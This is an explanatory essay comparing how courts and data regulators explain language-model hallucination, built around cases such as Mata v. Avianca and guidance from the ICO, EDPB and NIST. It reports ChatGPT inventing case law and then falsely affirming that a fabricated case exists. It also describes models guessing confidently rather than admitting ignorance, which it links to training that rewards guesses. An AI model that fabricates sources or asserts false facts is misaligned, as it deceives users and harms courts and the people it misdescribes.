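# Do courts and regulators explain AI hallucination correctly?

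## What hallucination is, and what a correct explanation of it must do

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They answer many questions well, but some of their answers are false yet fluent, specific, and as confident in tone as the true ones. Researchers call these outputs hallucinations. A hallucination that invents something that does not exist, such as a court case or a quotation, is a fabrication.

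The best-known fabrications come from a lawsuit in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight from El Salvador, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) recounts that Schwartz first asked for an argument and received one that cited no cases. He then typed "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and, in Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up". One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a nonexistent case to which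 ChatGPT gave a docket number, a panel of three real judges and a page in the Federal Reporter. The docket number belongs to another appeal, and the page falls inside an unrelated decision. When Schwartz later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist".

Courts now often have to ask why a program supplied a false case when it could have supplied a real one or none. A public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, listed 2,184 court cases that raised this question in October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Regulators face a similar question when a chatbot makes a false statement about a living person. Many of these institutions blame the training data. Researchers attribute the errors to a combination of gaps in the data, the statistics of prediction and the way answers are graded. To judge between these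 explanations, readers need to know roughly how the programs are made and what an explanation of their errors has to achieve.

### How developers build a language model

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). Training software compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely. After many repetitions, the result is a base model, which amounts to a probability distribution over text. To write, the software draws a next word from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in this stage labels a statement true or false, so the model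 receives examples of fluent language but none marked as wrong.

A base model continues text rather than answering questions, so given one exam question, it may well produce a second. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers supply sample answers, collect human ratings or compute automatic scores, and adjust the model towards answers that do well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, that this stage often aims to reduce hallucination and does suppress some common misconceptions. It can also encourage hallucination if the scoring gives more for a lucky guess than for an admission of ignorance.

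The model works in probabilities, and it is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard illustration of weather forecasting, in which, for every value *t*, it should rain on about a fraction *t* of the days for which the forecast was *t*. It should rain, for example, on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, because in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which days will be wet.

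Calibration does not prevent hallucination either. Suppose a calibrated model has no information about someone's birthday. It will spread its probability roughly evenly, about 1 in 365 for each date. If the software then draws one date and prints it, the reader sees an almost certainly false date stated as fact, with no sign of how low its probability was.

A model abstains when it declines to answer or states that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. Instead of abstaining, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%,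 answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The similar shares of correct answers suggest that the two models had about the same factual knowledge, but o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often. Abstaining too often makes a model less useful, and nobody would use a program that avoided hallucination by always printing "I don't know".

The remaining term is retrieval, which means fetching documents, from the web or a legal database, and giving them to the model to answer from. This is roughly what Schwartz thought ChatGPT was doing, but the early 2023 version did not retrieve documents and generated its cases from probabilities learned in training. Systems that use retrieval still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues for hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems with retrieval.

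### Four failures under one name

Lawyers and journalists apply the word "hallucination" to false outputs that may have little else in common. *Varghese*, for example, is an invented source. The model almost certainly did not copy it from a faulty document, because no such document existed.

The text that ChatGPT produced for *Varghese* also fails in a different way, by misstating a real source. It gives the correct name and reference for *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a 1999 Supreme Court decision, but attributes to it a passage about the Montreal Convention that Castel could not find there. The model had apparently learned the name of the case from its training text, but not its contents. A model can also misstate a document it has been given. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine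 to 2021, although the source document gives the date as 2019. A data gap, meaning a fact that is absent from the training text or too rare in it to be learned, cannot explain this error, because the model was given the correct date. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), attributes such contradictions to misread context, confused names and biases in the training data.

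A model can also learn falsehoods from its training text. If thousands of web pages repeat that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model may repeat it too. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and cite several studies in which models reproduced errors from their training text. An institution that blames the data for this kind of mistake is right, because the model accurately learned what the text said and the text was wrong.

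An outdated fact looks like a hallucination but has a different origin. A precedent that a court later overruled was good law when people wrote about it, so removing every falsehood from the training text at that time would not have removed it. Newer training text might help, as might retrieval from a current database. Charlotin has a separate label for filings that rely on overturned case law, and applies it to a filing in *Tolbert v. State*, a Georgia appeal of January 2026. That filing also misrepresented a case and contained false quotations. Charlotin labels filings by the errors they contain, so the label doesn't show what caused them. A model may cite overruled law because its training text predates the overruling, or because it was trained on both decisions but failed to connect them.

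Some writers object to the word "hallucination". Human hallucination is a matter of perception, and Šekrst notes that a language model's outputs correspond, so far, to no underlying experience. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), objects that the term makes the programs look mad when they are guessing, as a student does on an exam question he cannot answer. A blog post that took up his argument, *Worth Reading* (2026), adds that a hallucination sounds like something for which nobody is responsible. Others prefer "confabulation", including a reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, who doubts that the models "know" they are doing it. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" in a narrower technical sense, for arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the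 next, as Kalai's three birthdays did. "Guess" and "confabulation" both imply a theory of the cause, which is a fair reason to keep "hallucination" while the cause is in dispute.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of a hallucination gives a cause. The natural way to test it is to ask whether the hallucination would go away if we removed that cause and changed nothing else.

Letter counting illustrates the test. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and arrives at the correct answer, 1. Part of the difficulty is that a model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), and spelling it out separates the letters. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training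 data. If so, the data do not explain the error, for example by a shortage of documents that count letters.

The same researchers also prove that pretraining on a text with no false statements would still lead to errors. So false statements in the training data cannot explain all of a model's errors, even if they explain why a model repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains.

The removal test has to be applied to the contrast that needs explaining. Castel writes of "prompts that caused ChatGPT to generate descriptions of fake cases", and this passes the test in one sense, because without the prompts there would have been no *Varghese*. But Schwartz's prompts explain only why ChatGPT produced something, not why it produced a false case instead of a real one or an admission that it had none.

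A failure can also have several causes at once. In the example of the unknown birthday, the model would probably have got the date right if it had appeared often enough in the training text, and would have given no false date if post-training had taught it to abstain when unsure. Both explanations are correct but incomplete, and it would be a mistake to present either as the only cause. In other cases, removing a cause makes the failure rarer without ending it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that flaws in the data and other limits guarantee a certain baseline of hallucination, which the incentives in training and testing amplify. For such causes, the useful question is how much less hallucination there would be without them.

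A measure that reduces the harm from hallucination does not necessarily reveal its cause. A lawyer who looks up every citation will keep false cases out of court, but lawyers' failure to check citations is not why language models hallucinate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward in post-training for saying "I don't know", and found that a moderate reward could significantly reduce incorrect answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This result does bear on the cause, because ordinary scoring gives no credit for "I don't know" and the experiment changed that.

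Yet courts mostly write about looking things up, and much of what they say, including their warnings, makes no causal claim. UNC Law Library mentions a court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. A court can adopt such a rule knowing only that false citations occur, not how they arise. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to take a course on the technology and set up "clear procedures" at her firm. Those procedures would be equally appropriate whether the citations came from bad data or from a tendency to guess.

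A rule of responsibility assumes even less. Castel's opinion opens by noting that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) describes a December 2025 case in which a California appeal court went further. Opposing counsel said that a brief's invented quotations appeared to be AI-generated. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $7,500 and held that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not AI was involved. A court that reasons this way cannot be faulted for getting the cause of hallucination wrong, because it has not named one.

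## How courts explain fabricated citations

Other courts do name a cause, and in January 2026 a New York appeal court named two in a single opinion, *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v. LeTennier* (Fisher, 2026). Jean LeTennier had defaulted on a loan secured by a property in Delaware County, lost the foreclosure case and then filed repeated motions to undo the judgment. His lawyer's opening brief on appeal cited six cases that do not exist, and by the end of the appeal the lawyer had cited at least 23 nonexistent cases across five filings. One of them, *Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v. Regan*, supposedly clarified the rule at the centre of the appeal, but its citation led to an Illinois case with a different name. The lawyer also cited a real decision, *Wells Fargo Bank v. Erobobo*, for the opposite of what it held.

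Fisher's court had never ruled on fabricated citations, so the opinion explains the technology before applying the law. In the main text, Fisher attributes hallucinations to a "variety of factors", namely too little training data, incorrect assumptions by the model and biases in the data. Footnote 6 moves from what a model learned from to what it does when it has not learned the answer. Because models are "designed to maximize the chance of giving an answer", they tend to give a wrong answer rather than indicate that they don't have the right one. Fisher calls the outcome "an inherent product" of generative AI.

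The two explanations are compatible, but Fisher does not connect them. The data explanation accompanies the general definition of hallucinations, just before a description of invented cases. The footnote belongs to a sentence about real cases whose holdings a model misstates, "often in favor of the user supplying the query". Read literally, the opinion attributes invented cases to the data and misreported cases to reluctance to admit ignorance. Fisher probably did not intend that distinction, since the California opinion quoted in the footnote uses the same words to explain every kind of fabricated authority.

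### Where the two explanations came from

Fisher took the first explanation from Google Cloud's *What are AI hallucinations?*, an undated web page that also promotes the company's services, and cited it with a link last opened two days before the decision. In the page's example of how faulty data could cause a hallucination, developers train a model to find cancer in medical images but include no images of healthy tissue, and the model then labels healthy tissue as cancerous. The page's other examples are a false forecast of rain, a fraud detector that flags a legitimate transaction and a scan that misses a tumour.

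All of these programs classify or forecast. None of the examples involves an invented source, the only kind of hallucination that mattered in LeTennier's opening brief. Fisher was otherwise careful to separate AI from generative AI, writing in a footnote to the same passage that they "are not the same thing" and that the opinion distinguishes them on purpose. Yet the opinion's definition of a hallucination comes from a page about AI in general, and the examples involve AI that is not generative.

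Fisher also changed the definition slightly. Google Cloud refers to "results that AI models generate", while Fisher refers to incorrect sources of information that "an AI database generates". A database stores records and returns them on request, so a false entry in one would be a problem with its data. ChatGPT had no such store of cases when it produced *Varghese*. The word "database" may be just a slip, but it makes the data explanation sound more natural.

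The second explanation spread further. Footnote 6 quotes the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), in which a leasing agent sued over unpaid wages and commissions. Of the 23 case quotations in her lawyer's opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, unlike those in *Mata v. Avianca*, but did not contain the quoted words. Presiding Justice Edmon, who wrote the opinion, published it "as a warning", noting that no California court had yet addressed the problem.

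Edmon attributed the explanation to a May 2025 article by Conor Murray on the *Forbes* website. Murray wrote that many models are built to maximise the chance of answering, so a bot is "more likely to give an incorrect response than admit it doesn't know something". When Fisher quoted the passage four months later, the usual note for an omitted citation replaced the reference to *Forbes*, and "bot" became "model". A reader of the New York opinion would naturally take the sentence for a California appeal court's own view.

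Murray's article appeared four months before Kalai and colleagues published their paper on the subject, so it cannot have relied on that paper. Edmon's opinion came out a week after the paper's companion article appeared on OpenAI's website. The sentence may still be correct, since a magazine can report a technical point accurately, but two appeal courts repeating it should not be counted as two independent confirmations.

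*Noland* also contains an explanation based on training data. To show that fabricated cases are hard to spot, Edmon quoted a federal court in Mississippi, in *Malone-Bey v. Lauderdale County School Board* (2025), on how closely they resemble real ones, down to the name of the court and the year. The quotation ends by attributing the fakes to models with "incomplete, biased, or otherwise flawed training data". It appears a few lines after Murray's explanation, and Edmon did not comment on the difference between the two.

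The California Court of Appeal also quotes a more useful observation from a South Carolina bankruptcy court. That court noted in *In re Richburg* (2025) that hallucinations are more likely where there are "little to no existing authorities" that clearly satisfy the request. Edmon's example is a lawyer who asks for a citation to support a principle that has no support. More data would not supply the citation, because no text can report a decision that no court has made. A correct response would be that there is no such case. Lawyers can also use this observation to identify the requests after which they should be most suspicious of a perfect answer.

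### The guidance for judges in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the judiciary has explained these errors in guidance for judges and their staff. The first edition of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023) explains that public chatbots generate their answers rather than taking them from authoritative databases. According to the guidance, the output is what the model predicts to be "the most likely combination of words", which is "not necessarily the most accurate answer". It later warns that AI tools may make up cases, citations and quotations, though it does not use the word "hallucination".

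The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) replaced that edition in April 2025 and added hallucination to its list of common terms. The new definition repeats the first two sentences of Google Cloud's page word for word, except that it adds "the model's statistical nature" to the list of causes, between insufficient training data and incorrect assumptions and biases. The guidance does not credit Google. Google Cloud's page has no date, so it is not certain which text came first, but Google is unlikely to have taken a definition for a page about cancer scans and fraud detectors from a glossary for judges. Both could also have copied a third text.

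The insertion is the only part of the definition that refers back to the passage on word prediction, which the April edition kept. Whoever drafted the definition seems to have noticed that Google's list left out the cause the guidance already gave. Other changes in the same edition put more emphasis on data. It added that the quality of an answer depends partly on "the quality of the underlying datasets", which may include misinformation, selective data or outdated data. The 2023 edition mentioned only how the user engages with the tool, including the prompts.

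The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) issued the third edition in October 2025 and left the definition unchanged. It added a reminder that "wrong" answers are "not infrequent" and a warning that a tool may also hallucinate the source material it cites. It also extended an earlier remark about the models' view of the law, which it now describes as based heavily on "US and historic law"; earlier editions mentioned only US law. This is a reasonable use of a data explanation, because the mix of training text is an obvious possible cause when a chatbot gives an English judge an American rule.

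All three editions are right to contrast chatbots with authoritative databases, but a later sentence in the same passage weakens the contrast by describing the prediction as based on "the documents and data that it holds as source information". This wording suggests that the model consults stored documents, but pretraining does not give it any to consult. None of the editions mentions that a model may guess when it could have answered "I don't know". An English judge who read only this guidance would therefore learn about word prediction and two of the causes in the New York and California opinions, data and incorrect assumptions, but not about the cause that Edmon took from *Forbes*.

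The word-prediction passage supports some of the advice that follows it. The guidance recommends AI tools for recalling material that a judge would recognise as correct, and calls them a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify. That advice is sensible for a program that produces likely wording, however good its training text is.

### Training, structures and prediction

A third American appeal court took its explanation of hallucination from OpenAI. Elrod (2026) wrote the opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In the appeal, which arose from a lawsuit over identity theft and credit reports, a lawyer filed a reply brief in which the judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. Elrod observes that hallucinations now often take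 this form, attaching false quotations or statements of law to real cases, and that these are harder to recognise than fake cases.

Elrod writes that the tendency to fabricate "arises from the training and structures of AI programs", and cites OpenAI's article. This wording could cover almost any technical explanation, since "training" could mean the text a model learns from, the prediction of the next word or the scoring of its answers. Kalai and colleagues are more specific in the article, where they partly blame scoring that favours a lucky guess over admitting ignorance. Elrod's source therefore fits Murray's explanation, but a reader of the opinion alone could not tell.

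Elrod also concludes from the cause that the problem "has no end in sight". The article gives weak support for this. People choose how to score models and could choose differently, so developers might reduce a problem that comes partly from scoring. The growing number of court cases at the time, which the opinion also cites, is better evidence.

In *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), Judge Amit Mehta was deciding what to do about Google's monopoly in internet search, which he had already ruled illegal. He had to describe how language models work because chatbots might come to compete with search engines. He defines language modelling as predicting the most likely next token, and adds that the ability to do this depends on "both the quality of the model and the amount of input data". When someone asks a chatbot a question, the model "makes a prediction about the answer", drawing on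 its training data.

This account treats data and prediction as parts of one process rather than as rival causes. Fisher cites the same Westlaw page of Mehta's opinion as background for both explanations in *LeTennier*. Mehta had an advantage over the judges in the citation cases, because generative AI was a contested subject at his hearing and witnesses testified about it. A judge deciding how much to fine a lawyer has little reason to hear an expert on why the software failed, and may have only a web page or a magazine article to rely on.

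*Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, contains no comparable theory. Later judges borrowed a legal rule from Castel's opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his line that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Edmon repeated it with full credit, and Fisher reached the same conclusion, citing *Mata*. Readers can therefore trace the rule to the court that laid it down, but they can't trace the technical explanations in the same way.

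### Four groups of explanation

Courts attribute fabricated citations to faults in the data, to word prediction, or to models' tendency to answer rather than abstain, and some explanations give no cause. Several authors fall into more than one of these four groups.

| Group | Who gave it | Words used | Where the explanation came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fisher, main text | "insufficient training data", with wrong assumptions and biases | Google Cloud |
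| Data | *Malone-Bey*, as quoted in *Noland* | "incomplete, biased, or otherwise flawed training data" | No source in the quotation |
| Word prediction | English guidance, 2023 | "the most likely combination of words" | No source given |
| Data and word prediction | English guidance, both 2025 editions | Google's list plus "the model's statistical nature" | Apparently Google Cloud, without credit |
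| Word prediction, with data | Mehta, on chatbots in general | "makes a prediction about the answer" | Findings after a hearing |
| Reluctance to abstain | Edmon, and Fisher in footnote 6 | "designed to maximize the chance of giving an answer" | Murray in *Forbes* |
| Reluctance to abstain, judging by its source | Elrod | "the training and structures of AI programs" | OpenAI |
| None | Castel | "the chatbot complied by making them up" | – |

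These examples are a selection, mostly of documents that give a cause, so they probably make judges look more inclined to offer explanations than they are. The table cannot show which group is largest, or whether American courts are moving from one to another. It does show that some courts only partly fit the charge of blaming the data. Fisher and Edmon both included the rival explanation, and the English guidance included word prediction before it included anything about insufficient data.

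Anyone who wanted to count the explanations courts give for fabricated citations would have to read the decisions, because Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases does not record the cause the court gave. It records who used the AI, which tool it was, what kind of error resulted and what the court did. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, more than triple the total of about 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave for the end of December 2025.

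The database has other limits. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where the use of AI was only alleged. He does not try to count every fake citation, and Robert notes that the database's coverage is strongest in the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 UK cases in October 2026, including suspected ones.

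The total number of cases is still rising, but the number added each quarter has recently fallen. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time he spoke to Robert. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and regards hallucination as "mostly a technical issue". Elrod wrote in February that the problem was "getting worse—not better", which the counts available then supported. By November the counts no longer clearly supported that claim, at least for cases that reach a written decision.

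### What the courts ordered

The orders in these cases do not vary with how the judges explained the fabrications. Castel, who named no cause, fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Fisher, who named two causes, ordered LeTennier's lawyer to pay $5,000 for the fabricated authorities and treated the frivolous appeal as a separate matter. Edmon ordered Noland's lawyer to pay $10,000 to the court and give his client a copy of the opinion, and had another copy sent to the State Bar. The court denied Noland's opponents their legal fees, partly because they had not noticed the fake quotations until the court raised them. In *Fletcher*, Elrod ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after she had not checked her brief and was then evasive about using AI.

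According to Fisher, courts setting a penalty consider how many cases or propositions were fake, whether there were fake quotations, and how far the fakes affected the proceedings. They also consider whether the lawyer carried on after a warning, admitted the error and showed remorse. All these factors concern the filing or the person who made it. LeTennier's lawyer did badly on most of them. More than half of his fake cases came after his opponent had pointed out the first ones, and at the hearing he estimated, apparently in his defence, that 90% of his citations were accurate.

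Penalties vary a good deal. Among Fisher's examples, a lawyer in Connecticut paid $500 for citing three nonexistent cases, while two firms in California paid $31,100 over nine incorrect citations and two nonexistent authorities. Charlotin records many warnings, especially to people without lawyers, and a few much heavier consequences. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. The next month, the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated a trial court's order in the same case.

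Lawyers have cited their ignorance of the technology as an excuse. Noland's lawyer told the court that he had not known AI could fabricate legal authority. The California Court of Appeal believed him but still fined him, because newspapers and courts had discussed the problem for years and the State Bar had warned in November 2023 that the output might be false. He could be on notice that the software invents cases without knowing why it does.

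All of these decisions rely on a lawyer's duty to check what they file. Edmon held that the lawyer responsible for a court paper should have "personally read and verified" every citation in it. Fisher compared generative AI to a paralegal or an intern, whose work a lawyer must also check. Castel relied on lawyers' existing responsibility for what they file. All three editions of the English guidance tell judges, in identical words, to check the accuracy of anything an AI tool provides before they use it. In the October 2025 edition, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also advises judges to remind people without lawyers that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

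The Fifth Circuit had considered a rule requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that no generative AI had helped prepare it or that a human had checked the result. According to Elrod, the court dropped the idea after receiving 13 comments, many of which objected that existing rules already required accuracy. The Sixth Circuit, another appeal court, took a similar position in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026. According to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the court held that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use" and listed six steps for meeting it.

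Court decisions from later in 2026 also focus on the conduct of the person who filed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. In November, Delaware's Court of Chancery issued an opinion in *Leiske v. Kidd* on a sanction over a lawyer's brief. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the lawyer had removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

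In England that month, the High Court dealt with a senior crown prosecutor who had cited a nonexistent precedent. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes at length a *Guardian* report tracing the citation to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation of how she came to rely on the case "unsatisfactory", but their criticism did not concern how the software came to invent it.

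## How regulators explain false output, and what they ask for

Judges in the citation cases did not need to explain the software, because each had someone in court to hold responsible. Regulators deal with the companies that build and sell language models, and can ask them to change the data, the training or the product, so a regulator's wrong explanation could do more harm. Few regulators blame the data alone, though, and most of those who name a cause mention probability or training. More often, the problem is that the measure they ask for follows poorly from the cause they name.

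### Accuracy about people and accuracy on a test

In Europe, much of the discussion concerns a rule that predates today's chatbots, the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR applies in the EU and, in a separate version, in the UK. Personal data (information relating to an identifiable person) that organisations process must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The accuracy required depends on the data's purpose, so an archive may keep an old address, and a file of opinions may contain mistaken ones.

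In April 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on how the accuracy principle applies to chatbots. Its *Generative AI third call for evidence* separates the principle from statistical accuracy, which is how often an AI system's output matches the correct answers in a test. If a chatbot gives the right birthday for 99 people out of 100, its statistical accuracy on that task is 99%, but the accuracy principle still applies to the false date attached to the hundredth person's name.

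Low statistical accuracy does not always breach the principle either. The ICO's example is a model that helps game designers think of storylines, which may produce ideas where "invented facts are associated with real people". A model that summarises customer complaints needs both kinds of accuracy, because the summary must reflect the documents and contain correct information about the customer. The principle does not cover errors that concern no living person. It probably would not cover most of what ChatGPT wrote about *Varghese*, although the claim that three real judges decided the case is a false statement about people.

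The ICO attributed hallucinations to "the probabilistic nature of generative AI models" and did not explain further. It discussed training data separately, saying that if a model's purpose requires accurate output, the developer should select and check the training data until it is accurate enough for that purpose. The ICO was particularly interested in developers who use text from social media and forums and give more weight to posts with more engagement, since a popular post may be false. It also asked for evidence on how to measure the relationship between inaccurate training data and inaccurate output.

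The ICO wanted developers who cannot foresee every use of their model to tell businesses and users clearly how far to rely on it. The ICO also suggested contracts that forbid unsuitable uses, monitoring of how people use the product, labels on the output, and confidence scores.

These measures match the two causes fairly well. Curation deals with data errors, because a model can't repeat a false accusation that it was never trained on. Warnings deal with the consequences of probabilistic output without changing the output. Confidence scores come closest to addressing the probabilistic cause itself. A guessed birthday would appear with a very low score, so the reader would know not to trust it, but only if the scores are calibrated. The ICO's examples did not include abstention, although a model that can produce a reliable score could also abstain when the score is low.

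### What accurate training data can do

Twenty-five organisations answered the consultation, and the ICO published its response in December 2024. The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* reports that several respondents, including a large developer of generative AI, argued that nobody could verify all the personal data in a training set, because there is no "ground truth" to check it against. They added that restricting training to accurate personal data would make the data less diverse and the models worse. Respondents from the creative industries thought text collected from the web was very likely to contain errors about people, and complained that developers disclose too little about their data for anyone to check. One law firm worried that if the warnings in the ICO's approach were enough to comply on their own, developers might put less effort into making their models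 accurate.

The ICO accepted that verification has limits but kept its position. It wrote that accurate training data "will not stop generative AI models from hallucinating" but "can constrain the margin of error". The first claim is correct and goes further than most of the courts did. It agrees with the proof by Kalai and colleagues that a model trained on error-free text would still make errors.

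The second half is plausible for data errors, but the ICO does not estimate the size of the effect, and its summary of the responses contains no measurement of the relationship it had asked about. Curation could even reduce accuracy. A developer who removes every statement about a person that it cannot verify will remove some true ones, and a model trained on less text about someone has more to guess. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much text the developer removes and how the model behaves when it lacks information. The legal case for curation is stronger than the technical one, because the accuracy principle applies to personal data in a training set whether or not the model later hallucinates.

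### Probability and the data protection authorities

In May 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published a report by its taskforce on ChatGPT. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the report as the board's first official document on the relationship between the GDPR and AI, and the report's views as preliminary. National investigations of OpenAI were still open at the time.

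According to a Reuters story on the Indian news site ThePrint, the taskforce said that because of "the probabilistic nature of the system", the "current training approach" produces a model that may give "biased or made up outputs". The word "current" leaves open the possibility that a different way of training might do better, but the taskforce did not specify which part of the training it meant. William Fry reports that the taskforce also noted that OpenAI processed the data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to give people accurate facts, but that users were likely to take its answers as accurate, including answers about individuals.

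The taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell users that the text may be biased or made up. That notice would suit errors caused by bad data just as well, so it does not follow specifically from the explanation. But the taskforce did not think a notice was enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's related view on fairness, that companies "should not transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects", meaning the people the data is about. The courts in the citation cases put the risk on the lawyer who used the software, and could do so because the lawyer chose to use it and could have checked the result. Someone falsely accused in a chatbot's output may never have used the chatbot. The taskforce therefore had good reason to demand more than a warning, but it left OpenAI to work out how a probabilistic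 system could comply.

Two months later, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information gave a much more detailed account of the technology in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The paper uses the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which a model handles as fragments, including "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "gel" and "ogen". Depending on the context, the model may follow "gel" with "ogen" to form the word for "lied", or with "b" to form the word for "yellow". Training gives the model numbers that represent such relationships, but the model does not store the name "Mia Müller" as text. Whatever it writes about her is "something newly produced" rather than an entry retrieved from a database.

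The Commissioner concluded from this that the accuracy principle does not apply to a model that contains no personal data, and that nobody can demand that its developer correct it. The principle does apply to the chatbot as a whole, including what users type in and what comes out. If a chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can ask the organisation running it to correct or erase the information.

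Unlike the data explanation, the technical half of the argument explains how a chatbot could accuse Mia Müller of lying when no document in its training text did. A developer who searched the text would find no false record. But the same reasoning undermines the remedy. If the chatbot produces each answer afresh, correcting one answer leaves the underlying probabilities unchanged, and the next user may receive the same accusation. To prevent this, the organisation has to change the model or add something that acts on future answers.

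Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble who supports the Hamburg approach, describes such additions in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These additions include filters that block harmful statements about individuals, and a check for removal requests before a chatbot writes about someone. He also reports the objection that "If it comes out, it must be in there", which critics support with facts that appear all over the web, such as Donald Trump's date of birth. A model's answer about such a fact is so stable that the difference from storage has little practical meaning. The Commissioner's description fits much better for a private person whom the training text hardly mentions.

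In December 2024, the EDPB was less categorical than Hamburg. Its Opinion 28/2024 holds that authorities must assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If a model is not anonymous, the argument that the accuracy principle does not apply to it fails.

### Standards and product rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains false output in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use generative AI. The framework calls the problem "confabulation", partly because commenters had objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. The change does little to address that objection, because psychiatrists also use "confabulation" to describe people. The definition covers false content that a system presents confidently,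 as well as output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output.

NIST considers confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because the models reproduce the statistical patterns of their training data and their output may be true or false. NIST expects confabulation to be a bigger problem with open-ended requests for long answers and in fields that require expertise, and legal research often involves both.

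The guidance labels each suggested action with the risks it addresses, so the measures can be compared with the stated cause. Many of the actions labelled "Confabulation" concern testing. NIST suggests comparing models on benchmarks before adapting one, checking developers' claims with empirically validated methods, and observing systems in realistic conditions. It advises organisations not to judge a system from a few anecdotes. It also advises them to verify the sources and citations in the system's output before and after release, which is close to the duty that courts impose on lawyers.

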